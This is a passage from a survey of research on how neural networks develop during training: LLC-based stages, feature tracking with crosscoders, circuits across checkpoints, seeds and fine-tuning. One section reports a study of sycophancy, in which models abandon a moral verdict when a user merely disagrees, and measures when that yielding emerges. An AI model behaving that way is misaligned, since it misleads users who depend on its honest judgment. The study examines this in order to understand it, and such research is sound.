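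Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked this prediction in a network small enough for exact calculations. The network has to compress six features into two numbers and then restore them. Its good solutions place the features at the corners of regular polygons. A pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. In the Bayesian version of the experiment, the main predicted switch between polygons occurred. Under gradient descent, the network moved between the same kinds of polygon, and the estimated LLC rose when the loss dropped. The researchers conjecture that each sudden change in training has an underlying Bayesian transition.

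### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rises. Starting from a checkpoint, they take many small, noisy steps. The gradient keeps the weights in places where the loss is low, and an added force pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

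λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint)

With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an LLC of about 11. If the loss hardly changes, the LLC is low and the model is in a region with a lot of redundancy.

The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true value. Lau and colleagues also found that the LLC can differ between networks with the same training loss. When they trained an image classifier with higher learning rates or smaller batches, its LLC was lower and its test accuracy higher, although the training loss fell to nearly zero in most cases.

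### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They placed a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage:

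| Training steps | Main changes they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns to predict from word pairs |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use word positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and the model begins to learn from context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

The order matches what other researchers have found with quite different methods. During the second stage, the heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads began to exchange information before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably.

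The stages are not sudden, however. Each boundary marks a point where the LLC curve levels off, and the second stage lasted 5,600 training steps. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for changes after drawing the boundaries. A model early in training is likely to be changing in some way during almost any period, so they would probably have found changes wherever the boundaries fell. Other seeds gave similar boundaries, which lessens this concern. The study shows that the LLC and the model's structure change together, but it doesn't show that either causes the other.

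In the crossover example, the LLC rises as the loss falls, but in the third stage of the language model the LLC fell, which does not fit the simple version of the theory. The LLC also fell for a long time in a second transformer, which learned linear relationships from examples in its input. During that period, many weights in the second model's last normalisation step shrank to zero, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The theory does allow for simplification, because a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy. But Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain these stages.

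### The LLC of a single attention head

A single number for the whole model can't show which parts are changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each head's LLC separately over training, using the same kind of two-layer transformer. They disturbed the weights of one head at a time and left all the others fixed.

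The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified by other means, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, the heads with the lowest LLCs performed tasks that a short rule can describe, such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with higher LLCs had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of typically three or four tokens, sometimes with other tokens in between.

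Wang and colleagues also measured the loss on different datasets. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on the model's training data, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, since removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and other structural patterns.

The same measurements, together with other interpretability methods, gave Wang and colleagues evidence for a previously undescribed multigram circuit that spans both layers. Individual heads can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues reasoned that this cooperation would probably begin in the third stage and might displace what the heads had already learned about simpler multigrams. To track that earlier knowledge separately,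 they measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simpler patterns. The LLC of the whole model also fell in the third stage, and Hoogland and colleagues thought this decrease might be related to interactions between heads.

Later research in this programme uses susceptibilities, a term borrowed from physics. A susceptibility measures how strongly a quantity tied to one component responds to a small shift in the data, such as slightly more code or legal text. Researchers can compare many components and kinds of data this way without measuring a separate LLC for each combination. But susceptibilities rely on the same kind of noisy sampling around a checkpoint, so they share many of the LLC's uncertainties.

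### Does the theory apply to ordinary training?

The most serious objection is that the free energy formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Bayesian probability can shift to any region of weights as soon as that region has the lowest free energy, but gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach it. In addition, the n in the formula counts examples, and the theory does not specify how many training steps correspond to a given n.

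In the toy network with the polygons, the two processes can pass through similar solutions, but that network has only a handful of weights. For transformers, Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy. Saddle-to-saddle theory also predicts that networks move from simple solutions to complex ones, and it describes gradient descent directly, although mainly in simplified networks. Rising LLCs are therefore only weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation. The LLC could be a useful measurement even if that explanation is wrong, because it is defined by the shape of the loss around a minimum, not by how training got there.

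The LLC estimates assume that the weights are at a minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so researchers can't check the estimates directly. Wang and colleagues believe that their method at least ranks the heads correctly, and its agreement with ablations and known head types supports this. Each noisy step takes about as much compute as a training step, and an estimate needs many steps at every checkpoint. Computing a separate curve for each head multiplies this compute by the number of heads.

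So far, researchers have mostly used the LLC to describe training runs after the fact. They can recognise a plateau in the curve only once it has ended, and Hoogland and colleagues chose an architecture already known to form induction heads. The multigram circuit is more impressive in this respect because the measurements led to something new. An advantage over the progress measures for modular addition is that the LLC can detect a change without anyone knowing the mechanism beforehand, though someone still has to work out what changed. (A later section discusses "patterning", which uses this theory to shape training.)

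### What "phase transition" means

Researchers use the term "phase transition" for several different things:

- In physics, it means an abrupt change in a material, such as water freezing. In the mathematical theory, the change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so no real network can have a phase transition in this strict sense.
- In research on model size, it means that an ability is missing in smaller models and present in larger ones.
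- In research on training, it means a rapid change in one model's loss, behaviour or structure. Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition.
- In singular learning theory, it means that the most probable region of weights changes as the number of examples grows.

Evidence for one kind of transition is often not evidence for another. The jumps between model sizes that Zhao and colleagues describe can occur even if no single run changes abruptly, because each point on the curve comes from a different run. Similarly, a Bayesian transition can exist in theory while gradient descent stays at the same solution. Even within one run, whether a change counts as sudden depends on the time scale. The addition circuit formed over roughly 8,000 epochs, which would look like a single step if checkpoints were saved only every 10,000 epochs.

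## What happens to features and circuits as a language model is trained?

An LLC curve can show that an attention head is changing, but not what the head is starting to represent. To find that out, several groups now track individual features and circuits across checkpoints. In the Pythia models, most of the features they find begin to form within the first 1% of training, and many keep changing after the model's behaviour has settled. Fine-tuning sometimes strengthens existing mechanisms and sometimes adds new ones.

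### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

The direction that represents plural nouns at one checkpoint may represent something else at a later one, because training keeps changing the weights that write and read it. Barez and colleagues note that a feature at one checkpoint therefore doesn't automatically correspond to a feature at another, and that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on others.

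One solution is to train a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs features that respond similarly to the same texts and links these pairs into lineages. But autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features, so a lineage can break even if the model hasn't changed. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reduces this problem by training the autoencoders in sequence, starting each from the previous one's weights, so a feature usually keeps the same index across checkpoints.

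A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary, because it is a single sparse autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once. For an input x, it reads the activations aₜ(x) from every checkpoint t and computes one shared list of feature strengths:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

Here Eₜ and b are learned weights, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint from the shared list, using a separate direction dᵢₜ for each feature i at each checkpoint:

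âₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢₜ + cₜ

Training minimises

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢₜ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, with strength λ, for using many features. Because fᵢ(x) is the same for all checkpoints, a feature can be absent from a checkpoint only if its direction there has a length near zero. If the lengths for a feature are 0 at step 512, 0.8 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 10,000, it formed mostly between steps 512 and 2,000. The angle between its directions at two checkpoints shows how far it has rotated.

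### Most features begin near step 1,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features existed in the random weights before training. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some reached full strength abruptly and others gradually.

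Once formed, features tended to last. Most were present in over 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, since a feature that appears at step 1,000 and never disappears is present in 21 of them, or 66%. The features' directions turned almost 90 degrees around step 1,000 and then rotated slowly. The initial turn may mean little for features that hardly existed before it.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31, across 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity). In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads appear in Pythia around step 1,000, so many induction features seem to develop long after the first induction heads.

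Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. In the first, the loss falls quickly as the model matches the frequencies of single words and word pairs, and few new features form. In the second, many more features form and have to share the available dimensions. The researchers measured this sharing by giving each feature a dimensionality, which is 1 if no other feature overlaps with its direction and 1/2 if it shares that direction with one equally strong feature. Around the change between phases, the sum of these values fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that features present in the randomly initialized weights were compressed to make room for new ones. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training.

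They did test whether the features affect behaviour. For sentences like *The teachers near the desk are*, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice of verb:

contribution = (change in the feature's strength when the subject becomes singular) × (effect of that strength on the model's preference for the right verb)

Features for plural nouns appeared first, then features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. The same was true of two other tasks. The features that mattered most for agreement changed during training, much as the attention heads did in the study by Yao and colleagues.

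*Crosscoding Through Time* also found changes after accuracy had levelled off. In Pythia-1B, features that detected particular tokens gave way to ones that detected grammatical groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly report that Pythia models started to favour correct word forms by about 100 million training tokens, but their internal representations of the words settled only after 100 billion. They take this to mean that models learn word forms before meanings. However, they measured how similar each representation was to its final state, and a representation can carry meaning before it stops changing.

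### Learning to express what the model has encoded

Features in the middle of a network affect its predictions only through the readout, the table of weights that turns the last layer's activations into a score for each token. The score for a token is h·w, where h is the list of activations and w is the token's row in the table. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

An improvement in the model's output can therefore come from better activations, a better readout or both.

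He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these contributions by combining the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. They also fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, when Ge and colleagues also saw most features begin. In Pythia-160M, all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, became recognisable in the readout's rows by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B showed its largest changes at a similar stage, but they were not clearly distinguishable from chance.

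By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose verbs at chance. Slow learning in the readout can't fully explain this, because substituting readouts from other intermediate checkpoints didn't improve the model's choices. The information was not yet in a direction that these readouts could use. A later readout did help on ordinary text, where applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's activations from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50.

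The best causal evidence comes from small models that He and colleagues trained with different learning rates for the readout. At four times the normal rate, readout features typically peaked at step 32 instead of step 64, and at a quarter of the normal rate they peaked at step 128. With a faster readout, the gap between what a probe could detect and what the model expressed also closed sooner. Early in training, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 lower than the baseline, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. Someone who compared these models only at an early checkpoint could therefore have mistaken a faster readout for a better training method. The experiment used only one model per setting, and each had 31 million parameters, with 42% of them in the readout, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

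The same study shows how much the choice of checkpoints can affect the results. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B's readout, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. The early features may still be real, because a crosscoder can't find features that exist only at checkpoints it never receives. But the 24% depends partly on how many very early checkpoints the study included, not only on the model. The same concern applies to the fading features that Ge and colleagues describe, because 11 of their 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000.

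### When is a small set of concepts enough?

A feature can last through training without the model needing it. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) therefore tested which parts of a layer's activations are enough to preserve the model's output. They split the activations into candidate concepts, gave each a weight between 0 and 1, replaced the original activations with the weighted sum, and ran the rest of the model. They did this at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven models, including three Pythia models.

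Weights chosen to preserve the model's predictions added up to only 6.6% of the maximum, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Weights chosen to reproduce the layer's activations added up to 73% of the maximum. The sets of weights that preserved predictions reproduced the activations hardly better than the layer's average would. Much of the variation in a layer therefore seems to have little effect on the next prediction.

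The study does not establish when a concept becomes sufficient. It used only one setting for the trade-off between small concept sets and accurate predictions, and it did not follow individual concepts between checkpoints. At later checkpoints, replacing activations with the chosen concepts distorted the output more in Pythia but less in EuroBERT-210M.

### Agreement circuits in different languages

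Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, examined whether multilingual models use the same attention heads for subject-verb agreement in different languages. For each language, they applied activation patching to one head at a time and measured how much this restored the correct verb form. They could then compare which heads were important in each language.

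Among languages that change the verb to fit the subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. English changes the verb in the present tense only for *he*, *she* or *it*, and its map was closest to those of the other languages in these cases. Across eight checkpoints of BLOOM-1b7, from step 1,000 to step 300,000, the maps for different languages generally became more alike, although some pairs converged early and others slowly. This suggests that the shared circuit develops during training. The evidence is limited to one model's checkpoints, to attention heads, and to prompts that explicitly ask for a conjugation.

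### How models learn facts

Grammatical rules apply to many sentences, but a model has to learn each person's birthplace separately. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on invented biographies. Their default model had 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Each person had a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the model on sentences it had not seen about that person, so it could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

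The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was. If birthplaces were spread evenly over 100 cities, for example, a model that had learned only this would have a loss of 4.6 when predicting a city. The loss then stayed at the level expected without information about individuals, for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The models began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

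During the plateau, the model builds the circuit it will use to recall facts. In the usual account, an early attention layer combines the parts of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers then look up what they have stored about the person, and a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Without this last step, errors in predicting an attribute, such as a city, hardly change how the model processes the name, so the model learns slowly.

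To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training, then trained new models from scratch with these patterns in place of their own. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At those steps, attention was mostly on words that reveal the type of attribute, such as *born*, and too little on the name.

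Models left the plateau sooner when some people appeared in the training data more often than others, but then learned less about the rare ones. Training first on a small group and then on everyone shortened the plateau without this drawback, because the recall circuit also worked for new people. Once the models had learned facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident, wrong answers about people who weren't in it.

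When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the model only on biographies of new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed. A small feed-forward network without attention forgot in much the same way, so the new training probably damaged the stored facts rather than the circuit that retrieves them. Mixing in old biographies helped but did not prevent the initial loss.

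*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports less stability in a language model that continued pretraining on additional text. The circuits extracted for recalling facts changed repeatedly between epochs, even though the new text resembled the original training data. Factual performance peaked at the seventh of ten epochs. The extracted circuits consist of the connections that a scoring method ranks highest, so small changes in the ranking may cause some of the turnover. That could partly explain the contrast with the stable attention patterns in the biography experiments.

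### Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms?

Early circuit studies suggested that fine-tuning mainly strengthens what pretraining has built. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. The original model's circuit was still present in three fine-tuned models and did the same job, with some additional components. The researchers also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original one to find out where their improvement came from.

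*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning models to complete sentences such as *Ryan and Adam went to the store. Ryan gave the pen to* with *Adam*. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing components, even attention heads that make the right answer less likely, and produced new components that did the same things.

The original models could already do both tasks to some extent, but *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that people usually fine-tune a model because it performs poorly. On five mathematical tasks where fine-tuning brought large improvements, it found new circuits, and the connections between components changed more than the components themselves. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if fine-tuning reuses a suitable mechanism where one exists and otherwise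 rewires the available parts. In line with this, Gidi and colleagues found that instruction tuning did little to change how similar agreement circuits were across languages in models that could already handle agreement.

Claims that fine-tuning has created a new feature need particular care. Barez and colleagues warn that crosscoders can report a feature as new when fine-tuning has only rotated an old one. Induction heads also replace one another during pretraining, and in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* the early set overlapped with the final one by only about a third. Finding different components after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned a different method. (A later section discusses attempts to steer what fine-tuning changes.)

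### How sycophancy develops

Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user's opinion or objection when the user offers no new evidence. Researchers often attribute it to post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant, because these stages can reward agreement. Huang and Cai (2026) tested this explanation in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 checkpoints from 30 open models and their earlier stages.

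In the main test, a narrator describes something they did, such as giving peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly peanut allergy, and the model has to judge whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. They ran each story once with each verdict. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The amount of yielding is

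P(changes verdict after disagreement) − P(changes verdict after a neutral remark)

averaged over both first verdicts. The neutral remark matters because models often change their answer without any pressure.

Most of the models already yielded before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, introduced data with instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint, while Apertus v1 8B did so to a similar degree only after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Post-training as a whole raised yielding in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 0.11.

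By contrast, two models trained from the same base differed in which questions they yielded on. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant model are both built on Llama-3.1 8B. On the peanut story, disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai measured how well an earlier checkpoint predicts where the finished model will give in to pressure. They first made a prediction from the checkpoint's answers without pressure, then calculated how much of the remaining error they could remove by adding its responses to pressure. One of the checkpoints came from just after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. For six finished models, adding this checkpoint's responses removed 85–98% of the error on the moral questions. Adding responses from a model trained differently from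 the same base removed at most 44%, and adding those from the base itself removed at most 15%.

Two models with the same base and similar average scores can need different tests. For Tülu-3 70B, researchers tried to list the 20% of questions on which disagreement had the largest effect. A list made from the model's own preference-training checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list made from a related model.

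Post-training does not always change the pattern this much. For five versions of OLMo-3 7B trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, the base removed between 33% and 94% of the error. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training may change the pattern most, but the training data also differed between these routes, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The study also does not identify the circuits involved. Adding information from a model's activations often improved the predictions, even for base models. In the OLMo-3 32B models, the base model's activations removed a further 17–18% of the error. The base model may therefore already contain some of what determines where the finished model will yield, even if the base model's answers don't show it. However, a successful prediction does not prove that the finished model uses that information.

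## How far can a finding about one finished model be trusted?

A circuit found in one finished model could be specific to that model. Even models trained from the same base can behave differently. Hermes-3 and Meta's assistant, for example, share a base model but gave in to users on different questions. To check whether a mechanism is more general, researchers look for it in other checkpoints, in models of other sizes and in runs with other seeds. For simple tasks, these models usually use the same general algorithm, but often with different heads and neurons. Finished models can also contain leftovers from early training. In addition, some interpretability methods give plausible results even on untrained networks.

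### The same steps with different heads

To finish the sentence about Ryan giving away the pen, a model has to pick the name that occurred only once. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the Pythia models do this in three steps:

- Induction heads and, in most sizes, heads that detect duplicate tokens register that *Ryan* has appeared twice.
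- S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads towards *Adam*.
- Name-mover heads copy *Adam* to the output, while copy-suppression heads make *Ryan* less likely.

They worked this out in the finished Pythia-160M, then tested whether earlier checkpoints and models of up to 2.8 billion parameters used the same steps. For each step, they measured the effect of removing the heads involved as a share of the effect of removing everything that could have influenced the same part of the circuit. Once the circuit had formed, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It changed little during the rest of training.

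The heads did change. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head predicted the next item in sequences such as days of the week, but lost this function late in training, just when a head in the last layer took it up. The model's performance stayed steady because other heads compensated.

In these tests, Tigges and colleagues looked for an algorithm they already knew from the end of training, so they could have missed an additional method that existed only earlier. They also tested only one training run per model size, on tasks that even small models can learn. Harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

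Findings may transfer less well between architectures. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that circuits in Qwen2.5 models are concentrated in fewer components than those in Pythia, and attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. The two families also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. Within Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck above a certain model size, a change that the smaller models alone gave no reason to expect.

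Components that look alike can also do different things. Trott studied heads that attend from an ambiguous word, such as *lamb*, to a word that clarifies its meaning, such as *marinated*. In small models, these heads often failed when the clarifying word moved to another position, so they may just have been attending to the previous word. The heads in larger models were more robust to these changes.

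### Runs that differ only in their seed

The PolyPythias models let researchers compare ten runs of the same size. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two science tests, agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were all choosing the same wrong default answers. It then settled at about 0.5, so runs with similar scores still disagreed on many individual questions.

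Two of the ten training runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with spikes in their loss and worse final scores. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. Someone who studied only one of these outliers could have mistaken the effects of unstable training for a general property of language models.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probability distributions of five runs per size. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

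KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token)·ln(p(token)/q(token))

If one run gives *are* a probability of 0.8 and *is* 0.2, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

The runs became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, when they were learning word frequencies. From then until about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as different from one another as before training. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were improving in different ways while they diverged. On rare words, the runs were more different at the end of training than at the start.

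*Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference talk, reports a similar late convergence in models with 1.7 billion parameters. But similar outputs do not show that two models share a mechanism. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore compared attention heads directly, using 50 runs of each smaller architecture and five of each larger one. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run, then averaged these similarities.

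In a model with eight layers, the average was close to 1 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than their stable neighbours, so researchers can't ignore them. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, made heads considerably more similar across seeds.

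The measure probably exaggerates the difference between layers. Heads in the first and last layers also resemble other heads in their own layer, which makes a good match easier to find. Because the measure compares only where heads attend, two heads can match even if they copy different information.

When a mechanism appears in training may vary less between runs than its exact form. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every training run of Pythia-14M.

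### Equal scores, different rules

Runs can also learn different rules without any difference in their test scores. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. In the training data, a model could succeed by checking that the parentheses were properly nested or just by counting whether there were equally many of each kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings where the two rules disagree:

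| String | Where it occurs | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Starts with "("? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | yes | yes | yes |
| `()))` | training | no | no | yes |
| `())(` | test only | yes | no | yes |
| `)(()` | test only | yes | no | no |

All the models scored at least 99% on new strings of the kinds seen in training. On the test strings, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the seed.

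A third group accepted the test strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the others. These models can't have used that rule on familiar strings, where it would have given them only 75% accuracy. They all had a single layer and no weight decay. Other single-layer models behaved this way for part of training before they settled on counting. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from an early circuit that the model later learns to suppress, but only on the kinds of string it was trained on.

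Models that followed the same rule did not all work the same way. Many of the nesting models had attention heads that tracked where a string broke the rule, but these heads came in two main types. Ablation showed that some of them worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the model would follow it. Removing a head also had effects on familiar strings that were only weakly related to its effects on unfamiliar ones. Ablating a component on ordinary data may therefore reveal little about what it does on other data.

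### Is a circuit specific to its task?

A circuit may recur across examples simply because the model needs those parts for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and feed-forward layers with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then calculated two quantities:

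reuse = average share of an example's selected components that belong to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The random components match the circuit in number and type. If the model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random components and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

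Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward layers had a median reuse of 88.6% across examples of a task, and most were necessary for their tasks. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit, so these circuits described the model in general more than the task. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to a task, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied from example to example, with a reuse of only 3.9%.

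Reuse is high partly because there are so few large components. Gemma 2 2B has only 234, including 26 feed-forward layers. Its circuits had about 24 components, over 90% of them feed-forward layers, so circuits for different tasks were almost certain to overlap heavily.

The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. For the same task, two methods for estimating each component's effect produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. With the main method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

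Smaller units were also less reproducible in two other studies. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated its circuit search on the protein model ESM-3 with five seeds. At least four of the five circuits included 149 of the 180 attention heads found in any circuit (83%), compared with 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons (36%). In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds shared 91.8% of their features when each had 512 features, but only 54.5% when each had 32,768. Both studies varied the seed of the analysis and did not retrain the model being analyzed.

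Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, this time counting only components selected in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. At the early checkpoints, the model still scored close to chance on addition and most of the multiple-choice questions, so high reuse does not mean that a model has a working mechanism for the task.

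On the task with two names, the model did rely on a circuit, this time made of the top 30% of components. Its necessity was between 0.5 and 0.7 from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, then fell to between 0.09 and 0.13 after a short final stage on curated data. The estimate is uncertain because the model has only 272 components, and removing even a few at random does a lot of damage. Still, a circuit that seemed essential for most of training could be a poor guide to the released model.

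### Neurons left over from early training

Some neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others. A neuron's selectivity is (m − r)/(m + r), where m is its average activation for its preferred class and r is its average activation for the remaining classes. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.1, its selectivity is 0.8. When a neuron responds mainly to buses, a natural assumption is that the network uses it to recognise buses.

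Experiments contradicted this assumption. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it would harm the network's performance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, then added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss, which improved one network's test accuracy by more than two percentage points. It is unclear why training produces selective neurons if networks do not need them.

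In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as it trained on ImageNet photographs. Class-selective neurons appeared within the first few epochs, then became much rarer but did not disappear. Removing them during this early phase harmed the network. Penalising selectivity early in training also damaged the final network, but penalising it later made little difference.

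The selective neurons in the finished network therefore seem to be left over from an early solution. The researchers speculate that early in training, when the network was still nearly linear, these neurons gave it a simple shortcut for telling classes apart, but they did not establish how this helped later learning. The earlier experiment, in which a penalty on selectivity throughout training improved accuracy, used a smaller network and different images, so the importance of early selectivity may depend on details like these.

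### Changing when a structure forms

In many language models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Researchers have long disagreed about whether these patterns explain a model's grammatical ability or merely accompany it. Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by changing when the patterns could form during training.

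"Sudden Drops in the Loss" studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It measured syntactic attention structure by checking how often the best attention head for each grammatical relation attended to the right word. This structure appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, and BERT's scores on BLiMP's grammatical tests improved sharply afterward.

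This order is consistent with the structure causing the improvement, but something else could have caused both. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

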